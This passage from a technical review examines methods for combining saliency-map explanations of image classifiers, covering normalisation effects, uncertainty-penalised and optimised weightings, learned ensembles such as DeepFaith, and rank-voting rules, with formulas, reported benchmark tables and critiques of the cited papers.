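AGG-Mean looks as if it gave every method an equal vote, but the normalisation decides how much each vote counts. Most normalisations subtract a constant $c_j$ from map $j$ and divide the result by a scale $s_j$. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{E_j-c_j}{s_j} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}E_j - \text{constant}$$

Subtracting a constant from every pixel's score doesn't change the order of the pixels, so for a deletion test the "plain" average is a weighted average in which method $j$ has weight $1/s_j$. Here $s_j$ is the sum of the method's scores if they are scaled to sum to one, their range if they are scaled linearly to between 0 and 1, and their standard deviation if they are standardised.

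The choice of normalization can reverse the ranking of regions. Suppose one method returns (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for four regions, and two others both return (0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3). All three maps sum to one, and their average is (0.39, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), so region 1 ranks first. Linear scaling to the range 0 to 1 changes the first map to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other two to (0, 1, 1, 1). Their average is then (0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67), so region 1 ranks last. Scaling to a sum of one favours concentrated maps because their peaks are high, whereas linear scaling favours maps with many high scores.

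*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) reports the same effects on real maps. It averages seven methods on ResNet-18: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE, PolyCAM (which combines feature maps from all the convolutional layers) and iGOS++ (which optimises a mask over the image). Without normalisation, PolyCAM's large scores outweighed the others. With linear scaling, Grad-CAM and RISE had more influence on the average because their maps have many high scores.

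Mahlau and Nolde then compared four normalisations on 2,000 ImageNet images. Linear scaling gave the best insertion score. Dividing by the sum of absolute scores, which matches Rieger and Hansen's normalisation for positive maps, gave one of the two best deletion scores. Standardisation came a close second on both tests, and Mahlau and Nolde recommend it as a compromise. The best weights thus depend on the metric, just as the best single method does.

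Some normalisations make averaging worse than not averaging. For *NormEnsembleXAI* (2024), Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek combined twelve methods on ResNet-18 with images from 50 ImageNet classes. They tried three normalisations, each with the mean, the maximum and the minimum of the maps. These are the results for the mean:

| Measure | Typical method | Mean and standard deviation | Median and interquartile range | Second-moment scaling |
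|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, a deletion test (lower is better) | 0.051 | 0.023 | 0.061 | 0.023 |
| Change under small image changes (lower is better) | 0.549 | 0.325 | 1.064 | 0.314 |
| Similarity to the map for a random other class (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.107 | 0.344 | 0.167 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Sparseness (higher is better) | 0.553 | 0.462 | 0.728 | 0.469 |

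Second-moment scaling divides by the standard deviation without subtracting anything. It gives nearly the same results as full standardisation, as the formula for the average suggests. With the median and interquartile range, however, the average of the same twelve methods is less faithful than the typical method and changes about twice as much when the image changes slightly.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues attribute the instability to the median and interquartile range, which are not smooth functions. The hidden weighting is another possible cause. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, is close to zero for a map that is almost blank except for a few bright pixels, so such a map gets an enormous weight. The combined map's high sparseness (0.728, compared with 0.462 under standardisation) fits this explanation.

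This is consistent with the identity, under which an average always has a smaller squared distance from a fixed map than the typical method does. The identity applies after normalisation and doesn't cover pixel flipping or stability.

Averaging also did less well against the best single method than in Rieger and Hansen's experiment. On each of the five measures, at least one of the twelve methods beat all the ensembles, although it was a different method each time. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues say the advantage of an ensemble is that it performs satisfactorily on every measure. That is a reasonable argument for using one when all five properties are needed, but a user who cares mainly about faithfulness would do better with the most faithful single method, if they can identify it.

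The choice of methods also acts as a weighting. Five of the twelve (LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Feature Ablation and Shapley Value Sampling) remove parts of the image and record the output, so this approach counts five times. In AGG-Mean, Saliency effectively counts twice, once directly and once through SmoothGrad.

Averaging can also cancel out scores with opposite signs. If one method gives a pixel 0.4 and another gives it −0.4, the average is zero, the same as for a pixel that both methods score as zero. Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues warn about this loss of information and point out that subtracting the mean or median can flip signs. For example, subtracting the mean of 0.25 from the map (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) gives (0.25, 0.05, −0.05, −0.25). The order is the same, but region 3 now looks like evidence against the class. Rieger and Hansen avoided both problems by dropping negative scores,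 but this also removed all real evidence against the class.

### Penalising disagreement

AGG-Var was an early attempt to use the disagreement between methods instead of just averaging it away. Mahlau and Nolde tested it alongside several formulas from Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing which experiment to run next. The simplest of these is the upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean:

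$$\text{UCB}_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon\,\sigma_i$$

In Bayesian optimisation $\varepsilon$ is positive, because an uncertain option is worth exploring. Mahlau and Nolde made it negative, which lowers a pixel's score when the methods disagree about it. With $\varepsilon = -0.5$, a pixel with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 0.4, so it ranks below a pixel that every method scores at 0.5.

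They tuned the settings on ImageNet and then used them unchanged on a second dataset, photographs of German traffic signs. The table includes four of the schemes they tested and the plain average:

| Scheme | ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | Traffic signs, insertion | Traffic signs, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.3808 | 0.0296 | 0.6740 | 0.0667 |
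| AGG-Var | 0.3819 | 0.0296 | 0.6739 | 0.0671 |
| UCB | 0.3896 | 0.0298 | 0.6798 | 0.0657 |
| Lower quartile of the scores | 0.3713 | 0.0295 | 0.6720 | 0.0675 |
| Expected improvement | 0.3397 | 0.0298 | 0.6681 | 0.0673 |

UCB has the best score in three of the four columns, but it improves on the average's insertion score by only 2% on ImageNet and 1% on the traffic signs. AGG-Var is practically the same as the average. Expected improvement, another formula from Bayesian optimisation, does worse than the average on every test. It tends to divide the image into important and unimportant areas. This makes the picture clear but gives many pixels nearly the same score, and insertion and deletion depend on a fine ordering of the pixels.

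A more elaborate scheme did not transfer well either. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* trains a small two-layer network, without labels, to combine the maps. Its abstract reports better results than popular single methods and basic ensembles. Mahlau and Nolde could not reproduce the paper's low deletion scores with their own networks and data. With settings tuned on ImageNet, the method had an insertion score of 0.631 on the traffic signs, well below the plain average's 0.674.

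On ImageNet, the plain average had a better insertion score than any of its seven components. Its deletion score was close to the best, but Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and iGOS++ all beat it. Those three were much worse on insertion, so Mahlau and Nolde consider the average better overall. As in the other experiments, whether the average beats the best single method depends on the test.

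Mahlau and Nolde also started with the best single method and added the others in order of quality. The insertion score fell when they added the fourth, fifth and seventh methods, and the best deletion score came from an average of only two. Adding weak methods hurt UCB less than it hurt the average. UCB worked better for large ensembles, and the average worked better for small ones. They still recommend combining all available methods with UCB, because the losses were small and finding the best subset for each application would be tedious.

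## Weighting the methods separately for each image

AGG-Mean, AGG-Var and UCB apply one formula to every image. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead fit a new set of weights for each prediction. A method can then count heavily for one photograph and drop out for the next. If $\phi^i$ is the map from method $i$ and there are $k$ methods, the combined map is

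$$\phi^\omega(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,\phi^i(x),\qquad \omega_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i\omega_i=1$$

When every weight equals $1/k$, this is AGG-Mean. Before combining the maps, Decker and colleagues take the absolute value of every score and divide each map by its highest value, so all scores lie between 0 and 1. This makes the maps comparable but removes the distinction between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

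### Turning a metric into weights

The method works for any metric with the form

$$Q(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \gamma_1\phi-\gamma_2\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma_1$ extracts something from the map and $\gamma_2$ is the value it should have. For Infidelity, $\gamma_1$ adds up the scores in the altered part of the image, and $\gamma_2$ is the change in the output. For Average-Sensitivity (in a squared version), $\gamma_1$ leaves the map as it is, and $\gamma_2$ is the map for a noisy copy of the image. Lower is better for both.

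Let $e_i$ be the error of method $i$ on one random sample. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combined map is $\sum_i\omega_i e_i$. Its score is therefore

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\sum_j \omega_i\omega_j M_{ij},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathbb{E}[e_i\cdot e_j]$$

The diagonal entries of $M$ are the scores of the individual methods, and the other entries measure how far the errors of two methods point in the same direction. For seven methods, $M$ has only 28 distinct entries. Once the software has estimated them, it can score any set of weights without running the network again. Finding the best weights is then a convex quadratic program, which means minimising a convex quadratic function under linear constraints. Any local minimum is also a global one, and standard solvers find it quickly.

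Decker and colleagues use three versions. AGG-Robust minimises Average-Sensitivity, AGG-Faith minimises Infidelity, and AGG-Opt minimises the sum of the two. Before adding the two metrics' matrices, they divide each by its overall size so that neither metric dominates.

Suppose two methods' maps change under noise by squared amounts of 1 and 4 on average, and the changes are uncorrelated. If the first method has weight $\omega$, the combined map changes by

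$$\omega^2\cdot 1+(1-\omega)^2\cdot 4$$

Equal weights give a change of $0.25+1=1.25$, which is worse than using the steadier method alone. The change is smallest at $\omega=0.8$, where it is $0.64+0.16=0.80$. Including a small share of the less steady method helps because its changes partly cancel those of the steadier one.

This depends on the correlation. The table also includes a case where the average product of the two changes is 1, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

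| Weights | Uncorrelated changes | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With the correlation, no weighting beats the steadier method alone. In general, the worse of two methods gets some weight only if the average product $M_{12}$ is smaller than the better method's own score. The program therefore selects methods as well as weighting them, and it gives no weight to a method that mostly repeats a better one.

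### What the theorems guarantee

For any weights, good or bad, the combined map scores at least as well as the weighted average of the single scores:

$$Q(\phi^\omega)=\sum_i\omega_i Q(\phi^i)-\mathbb{E}\sum_i\omega_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2,\qquad \bar e=\sum_j\omega_j e_j$$

This is Rieger and Hansen's identity with a metric in place of the true map, so it does not assume that a true map exists. In the example, equal weights give a weighted average of 2.5 and a combined score of 1.25.

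Decker and colleagues write the last term as the spread between the maps themselves. That is correct for Infidelity, where every method has the same target. For Average-Sensitivity, each method's target is its own map of the noisy image, so the term should be the spread between the maps' changes under noise. If it were the spread between the maps, combining two different maps that never change under noise would give a negative squared change, which is impossible. The guarantee still holds after this correction, but the gain comes from methods that react differently to noise rather than from methods that highlight different regions.

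Beating the best single method requires optimal weights. The program allows a weight of 1 on one method, which is the same as using that method alone, and it also allows equal weights, which give the plain average. Its solution is therefore never worse than any single method or the plain average on the samples used for fitting.

New samples are harder, because the program may have fitted the accidents of the old ones. With $m$ fitting samples, Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated weights $\hat\omega$ satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

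$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega})-\min_\omega Q(\phi^\omega)\le C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the bound, but the constant $C$ is large. The proof sets it to at least five times the largest squared error that any single method can make. With seven methods, 50 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is at least 3.9 times that error, while the true gap can't be larger than the error itself. The bound therefore rules nothing out without more than 770 samples. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the long run, but the evidence that 50 samples are enough has to come from experiments.

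### Results on ImageNet

In their main experiments, Decker and colleagues used 500 random ImageNet images. For each image, they fitted the weights on 50 random alterations and scored the result on 200 new ones. For Average-Sensitivity, they added uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. For Infidelity, they replaced a random 20% of the image with a blurred version.

The sensitivity experiment combined Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Input times Gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. One of the five networks, MLP-Mixer, processes image patches without convolution or attention. It has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation does not apply to it. The "typical method" entry in the table is the mean of the individual methods' scores.

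| Network | Typical method | Best single method | Plain average | AGG-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.809 | 0.515 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.596 | 0.424 |
| AlexNet | 0.678 | 0.430 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.480 | 0.349 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.776 | 0.483 (Guided Backpropagation) | 0.529 | 0.410 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.899 | 0.747 (VarGrad) | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.901 | 0.554 (VarGrad) | 0.663 | 0.473 |

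The plain average is much steadier than the typical method on all five networks, and AGG-Var is slightly steadier than the plain average on each, but both beat the best single method only on MobileNet v2. AGG-Robust beats the best single method on all five, by 15% to 32%. It also has the lowest Max-Sensitivity on all five, although the program did not optimise that measure.

The Infidelity experiment used a different set of methods: Integrated Gradients, Input times Gradient, SmoothGrad, GradSHAP (a relative of Integrated Gradients), Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and EigenCAM, which builds its map from the principal component of the feature maps.

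| Network | Typical method | Best single method | Plain average | AGG-Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 2.834 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet-18 | 3.194 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNet v2 | 0.509 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.481 | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.416 | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

Here the plain average never beats the best single method, though it comes very close on MobileNet v2 and ResNet-18. AGG-Faith always beats the best single method, by 7% to 13%. On every network, it also has the highest faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between the scores in an altered area and the resulting change in output. But its best correlation is only 0.481, on ResNet-18, so the optimised map still predicts the network's responses rather poorly.

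These gains hold on new samples, but the program adapts to each image, while the best single method in each row is fixed for all 500. A user could also adapt to each image without combining maps, by scoring the seven maps on the same 50 samples and keeping the best. Decker and colleagues do not report that baseline, so their tables don't show how much of the gain comes from mixing maps rather than choosing among them.

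The advantage remained when other alterations replaced the blur. On ResNet-18, weights fitted with blurring had an Infidelity of 2.82 when the evaluation used zeros and 2.78 when it used the image's mean colour, compared with 3.14 and 3.10 for the best single methods. The pattern also held on four smaller datasets (CIFAR-10 and pictures of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue), though the skin lesions were nearly a tie, with AGG-Robust scoring 0.389 and VarGrad alone 0.390. The plain average did better for steadiness on these datasets, beating the best single method on three of the four, but Decker and colleagues had left Guided Backpropagation out. The plain average did not have the lowest Infidelity on any of the four.

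A map optimised for one property can do worse than the plain average on the other. AGG-Faith was less stable than the plain average on four of the five networks in the sensitivity experiment, and AGG-Robust had a higher Infidelity than the plain average on DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 and MobileNet v2. AGG-Opt avoids both problems with a modest trade-off, since it still beats the best single method on both metrics on every network tested. Decker and colleagues recommend it by default, and the results support that choice for users who need both properties.

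### How much the weights vary

For most methods, AGG-Opt's weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across the 500 images. The favoured methods also differed between networks. Decker and colleagues conclude that no single method can explain every prediction faithfully, which agrees with the shifting rankings in the benchmarks.

Some of the variation may be estimation noise. If two methods make nearly the same errors, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the score, so which method gets the weight can depend on which 50 samples were drawn. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient are related closely enough for this to happen. Refitting the weights for the same image with another 50 samples would show how large the effect is, but the paper does not report such a test.

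An experiment with LIME suggests that the weights carry information and are not just noise. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, which differed in the shape of the superpixels and in how strongly the fitting pushed small coefficients to zero. They compared 200 images in which the object filled less than a fifth of the picture with 200 in which it filled more than three fifths. On both VGG-16 and a vision transformer, the versions that kept only a few superpixels got significantly more weight when the object was small, which matches what a sensible user would choose by hand.

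Weights that change from image to image also make the maps harder to compare. If the map for one chest X-ray is mostly Grad-CAM and the map for the next is mostly SmoothGrad, the second may look grainier because of the change in method rather than any difference between the patients.

The measurement of steadiness has a related gap. Average-Sensitivity compares $\phi^\omega(x)$ with $\phi^\omega(x+\varepsilon)$, using the weights fitted to the original image for both. An engineer who received only the noisy copy would fit new weights to it, and if those differed from the original weights, the two maps could differ more than the score indicates. The reported figures describe the steadiness of a fixed mixture, and the whole procedure could be less steady.

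### Number of methods, types of method and cost

Decker and colleagues added methods one at a time on ResNet-18, using 100 images:

| Methods combined | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-Sensitivity, AGG-Robust | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Infidelity, AGG-Faith | 2.69 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

Nearly all the improvement came with the third method, and there was no measurable gain after the fifth. The third method was Guided Backpropagation, added to DeepLIFT and VarGrad. The experiment added the methods in only one order, so it can't show whether three methods are enough or whether Guided Backpropagation in particular made the difference. The weaker methods added later did no harm, whereas Mahlau and Nolde found that weak methods lowered the insertion score of a plain average.

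Combining different types of method helped a little. Three gradient-based methods reached an Average-Sensitivity of 0.65, three methods that remove parts of the image reached 0.49, and all six together reached 0.46. For Infidelity, the figures were 2.82, 2.92 and 2.76. Some of the mixed set's advantage may come from having twice as many methods, but the gains in the table level off as methods are added, which suggests that variety matters more. The theory also supports this, because different methods' errors cancel more when the errors differ.

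The computing time depends mainly on the metric. Infidelity requires computing each map only once and running 50 altered images through the network. Average-Sensitivity requires recomputing all seven maps for each of the 50 noisy copies, which adds 350 maps per image. On one graphics card, AGG-Faith took between 0.75 seconds (ResNet-18) and 1.49 seconds (DenseNet-121) per image, while AGG-Opt took 8.3 and 38.5 seconds. Decker and colleagues call this delay minor because critical decisions justify the wait. That is fair for a single medical scan, but 500 images at 38.5 seconds each take more than five hours.

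### What steadiness rewards

Guided Backpropagation is the most stable single method on VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18, but Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change when they randomised the network. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 technical review, repeats the conclusion that such a method can't help users understand the model, however well it does on other metrics. The method's stability and its insensitivity to the weights may have the same cause, since a map that depends mostly on the edges in the image changes little under faint noise or when the weights change.

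Optimising only for steadiness doesn't separate faithful maps from uninformative ones that are equally steady. If someone added a uniformly grey map to the set, AGG-Robust would give it all the weight and score a perfect zero. The scaling may introduce a milder bias. Each map is scaled to a maximum of 1, and the fitted objective doesn't divide the change in a map by the map's size. A map with a few bright pixels on a dark background can therefore look steady only because it has little to change.

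The gains do not depend entirely on Guided Backpropagation. Without it, AGG-Robust still beat VarGrad by 15% on MLP-Mixer and by 20% to 25% on three of the four smaller datasets. Giving Guided Backpropagation a large share of the weight is not necessarily a fault either, since the method passed the redesigned tests of Yona and Greenfeld. AGG-Opt's Infidelity term also penalises a grey map, which predicts the same change for any two areas of equal size. The parameter randomisation test would be an easy check, but nobody ran it on the optimised maps in these experiments.

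Decker and colleagues suggest that the randomisation test could become part of the objective. An appendix writes it as

$$Q(\phi_\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta}\,\lVert\phi_\theta(x)-\phi_{\tilde\theta}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ are the learned weights of the network and $\tilde\theta$ the randomised ones. The minus sign rewards maps that change. It also breaks the method, because every metric in their framework is an average of squares and can't be negative. With the sign reversed, the first guarantee reverses too, and a combined map can never do better than the weighted average of its components. Minimising this term alone would always select a single method, namely the one whose map changes most. As Binder and colleagues showed, that could simply be the noisiest.

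### When Infidelity and ROAD disagree

ROAD, the deletion test that replaces removed pixels with estimated values, provides an independent check on faithfulness. Decker and colleagues ran it on ResNet-18 at nine removal levels, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. The table gives the average change in the network's confidence across these levels, where lower is better.

| Map | ROAD |
|---|---|
| AGG-Robust | −10.37 |
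| AGG-Opt | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Plain average | −9.57 |
| AGG-Faith | −9.50 |
| SmoothGrad | −6.82 |
| Saliency | −5.18 |

The weights fitted to a faithfulness metric do worse on this faithfulness test than VarGrad alone, and slightly worse than equal weights. The weights fitted to steadiness, which don't use the network's output, do best.

One possible cause is the choice of replacement for deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model $f=w\cdot x+b$, the best possible maps rank pixels by $w_i x_i$ if the deletion test replaces pixels with zeros. Input times Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all do this. If the test adds uniform noise instead, the best maps rank pixels by $w_i$, as the signed gradient does. Method weights fitted to one replacement could therefore favour the wrong methods for another.

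This probably isn't the main cause, because AGG-Faith kept its lead on Infidelity when the evaluation replaced the blur with zeros or the mean colour. More likely, the results differ because the two tests use the map differently. Infidelity averages over random areas, each with a mixture of high and low scores, and depends on the size of the scores. ROAD uses only their order and starts with the highest-ranked pixels. AGG-Faith can therefore predict the effect of blurring an average area better than VarGrad does and still rank the wrong pixels first.

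AGG-Robust's success on ROAD is not clear evidence of faithfulness either. The two best single methods on ROAD are also the two steadiest, so weights that favour steadiness are likely to favour them. Rieger and Hansen's edge detector did well on IROF without using the network. Decker and colleagues' ROAD results include no control of this kind, so part of AGG-Robust's lead could come from outlining objects.

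### Weights taken from the class score

A newer scheme avoids the quadratic program. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, combine Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which uses the feature maps as masks and weights each one by the class score of the masked image. They set the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM map to zero, then give each map $L$ the weight

$$\beta=f_c(L\odot x)-f_c(x_{\text{black}})$$

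Dekdegue and colleagues weight each map according to the class score that remains when the map masks the image, minus the score of a black image, so maps that preserve more of the score get more weight. They then add the weighted maps and compare the sum with the Score-CAM map pixel by pixel. Where the two agree, the final map takes the higher value, and where they differ, it moves towards their average.

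They tested the parts on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using Average Drop, the percentage by which the class score falls when the map masks the image:

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 |
| Unweighted sum | 17.96 |
| With the lowest Grad-CAM scores removed | 17.10 |
| With weights for each image | 15.26 |
| With blending by agreement as well | 13.25 |

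The weights clearly help on this test, but they measure almost the same thing as the test. Average Drop also favours maps that cover a lot of the image. A map that was 1 everywhere would leave the picture intact and get a perfect score of zero, so adding maps and taking the higher value would improve the score even if the pixels were ranked no better. The final map scored 47.86 on insertion minus deletion, hardly more than the 47.62 of Group-CAM, a faster relative of Score-CAM. The final map's deletion score was worse than Group-CAM's. Fusion-CAM took 4.2 seconds per image, nearly all of it for Score-CAM.

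### Learned combinations

The weights in these schemes come from the network's responses to each image. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) takes them from the agreement between the maps instead. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a small probabilistic network with visible units for the data and hidden units for an unseen cause. Here each visible unit receives one method's score for a pixel, and a single hidden unit $h$ stands for whether the pixel is truly important. After training,

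$$P(h=1\mid s_1,\dots,s_N)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_n w_n s_n)}}$$

where $s_n$ is the score from method $n$, $w_n$ its learned weight and $b$ a constant. The formula preserves the order of the weighted sum, so with one set of weights for all pixels, the combined map ranks them exactly as a weighted average would.

The training needs no measure of faithfulness, but it assumes that a true map exists and that the methods' errors are independent given that map. SmoothGrad and Saliency violate the independence assumption. Borisov and colleagues, who devised the ensemble, argue that similar models often work well anyway. If most of the methods shared an error, however, the hidden unit would still encode it as part of the true map.

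The hidden unit can also end up upside down, with 1 meaning "unimportant", because both versions fit the data equally well. One remedy compares the top and bottom 5% of pixels with the plain average and inverts the map if they strongly disagree. The other scores both versions on the evaluation metric and keeps the better one, which gives the ensemble an advantage that the single methods don't have. These are the results for ResNet-18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

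| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Plain average | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| AGG-Var | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Boltzmann machine, comparison with the average | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Boltzmann machine, choice by metric | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

LIME alone scores best on insertion and ties on IROF, and Integrated Gradients ties with the fairer version on deletion. The ensemble does well on all three measures, which no single method does, but it does not outperform the single methods on every measure, although the abstract suggests it does. The researchers also included the photograph itself as one of the maps, which puts the plain average at a disadvantage because it can't give the photograph less weight.

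The ensemble's clearest advantage is that useless maps affect it less than they affect a plain average. When the researchers added fifteen maps of random noise to five real ones, the plain average became speckled, while the Boltzmann machine's map stayed recognisable. They showed this only with example pictures, and independent noise is the easiest case for a method that relies on agreement between maps. Mahlau and Nolde also failed to reproduce the low deletion scores, which is a further reason for caution.

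In *Solving the enigma*, Mamalakis, Mamalakis and colleagues (2024) instead train a larger network to produce the combined map from several maps and their weighted average. The training objective favours maps that are close to the average, faithful and low in complexity, measured as entropy. They report faithfulness 63% higher than the best single method's on ordinary photographs and 155% higher on three-dimensional brain scans. Faithfulness here is a correlation between attribution scores and output changes, so a 155% gain could be a rise from 0.10 to 0.255. The network is also trained on the same faithfulness measure used to evaluate it. Unlike a weighted average, it can highlight a pixel that none of the original methods marked, and only the part of the objective that keeps the map close to the average discourages this.

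In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) use existing methods mainly to supply training targets for a transformer. They computed maps for 20,000 ImageNet images with 14 methods and removed near-duplicates, so that related methods did not count several times. They then scored the remaining maps on ten faithfulness metrics and discarded any that fell below a threshold on even one. They trained the transformer first to imitate the surviving maps, then to make its scores correlate with the changes in the classifier's output when parts of the image are missing. Both stages helped. On DeiT, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.127 with both, 0.185 with imitation alone and 0.380 with correlation alone.

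DeepFaith had the best average rank over the ten metrics in all six image tasks. On ImageNet its average rank out of 15 methods was 3.3 for ResNet-50 and 4.4 for both EfficientNet-b0 and DeiT, so it usually ranked near the top on each metric rather than first. Guo and colleagues compared it only with single methods, using the same ten metrics they had used to filter its training maps. Comparing it with a plain average of the maps that passed the filter would have shown how much the learning adds. LIME and KernelSHAP were also weak baselines, because each used only ten altered copies of the image.

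Guo and colleagues prove that one map can be optimal on all ten metrics at once if its summed scores put every possible set of removed patches in the right order. Such a map does not always exist. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs and a ball. Removing either dog alone changes nothing, removing both lowers the model's score for "dog" by 0.9, and removing the ball lowers it by 0.1 whether or not one dog is missing. The map must then score the ball higher than the first dog, because removing the ball alone lowers the "dog" score more. But removing both dogs lowers it more than removing the second dog and the ball, so the map must also score the first dog higher than the ball, which is impossible.

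Once trained, DeepFaith takes about 3 milliseconds to explain a DeiT prediction on an ImageNet image, compared with about 14 for Grad-CAM. The 3 milliseconds exclude the time spent on the 280,000 maps used to train it. DeepFaith is fast because it takes only the image as input and doesn't use the classifier. If someone randomised the classifier's weights, DeepFaith would return the same map until it was retrained. It therefore can't show that a classifier has changed since the training, whereas the seven methods in Decker and colleagues' mixtures can in principle.

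*Learn to Rank* uses no component maps. It trains its explainer directly on smooth approximations of the deletion and insertion scores, and improves those scores on vision transformers. Such an improvement needs checking with a test not used in training, because Zhang and McMillan's optimiser reached the highest insertion scores with fragmented maps.

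## Combining rankings of image patches by voting

Plain averages and optimised weights both add up scores, so both depend on how the software scales each map beforehand. An alternative is to keep only each method's ranking of the image patches and combine the rankings with a voting rule, treating the methods as voters and the patches as candidates. Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested four such rules in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*. They conclude that voting beats the best single method, provided the user first removes the methods that don't fit the rule's statistical assumptions.

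### From scores to ranks

Xu and colleagues divide each image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, average the absolute scores within each patch and rank the patches. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches. Multiplying a method's scores by a thousand leaves its ranking unchanged, so no method can dominate just because its scores are larger. Ranking also avoids a problem found by Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues, who kept the scores and compared ways of normalising them. One normalisation made the average worse than the typical method.

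However, ranks discard the size of the scores. A method that gives three patches 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 produces the same ranking as one that gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, even though the second barely distinguishes them. This matters most for unimportant patches. If a method gives 200 patches scores close to zero, their order is mostly noise, but a voting rule may still count every position.

Ranking by absolute score also loses the sign. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives an example in which four features score 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2. The second feature ranks first, although it is strong evidence against the class.

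### Four voting rules

The Borda count gives a patch points for its place in each ranking. With four patches, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place none. Reciprocal rank fusion, a rule from information retrieval, instead gives a patch

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{k+r_j}$$

where $r_j$ is its rank according to method $j$ and $k$ is a constant, usually 60. Suppose three methods rank four patches ABCD, ACBD and DBCA:

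| Patch | Ranks | Borda | Fusion, $k=60$ | Fusion, $k=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | 0.0484 | 2.25 |
| B | 2, 3, 2 | 5 | 0.0481 | 1.33 |
| C | 3, 2, 3 | 4 | 0.0479 | 1.17 |
| D | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 0.0476 | 1.50 |

Borda and fusion with $k=60$ both return the ranking ABCD. With $k=0$, D moves from last place to second because a single first place counts for so much. Voting therefore avoids the choice of normalisation but requires choosing how much each place counts.

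With the usual constant, fusion is almost the same as Borda for four patches, but not for 256. With 256 patches, falling from 1st to 20th place lowers a patch's fusion score about 15 times as much as falling from 200th to 219th, whereas both falls lower its Borda score equally. Fusion is therefore less affected by the noisy order of the unimportant patches.

The Kemeny-Young rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to all the votes. The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of patches that they order differently. In the example, ABCD is at distance 0 from the first vote, 1 from the second and 5 from the third. The total of 6 is the lowest possible, because for each of the six pairs, either order contradicts at least one vote.

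*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) had already proposed this rule for attribution. It defines the combined map as the one closest to all the individual maps, so the choice of distance determines the method. Squared distance between scores gives the plain average (AGG-Mean), absolute distance gives the median at each pixel, and Kendall distance between rankings gives Kemeny-Young.

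Finding the Kemeny-Young ranking is hard. There are more than $10^{500}$ ways to order 256 patches, and no known algorithm is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues don't report whether they computed exact rankings or approximations.

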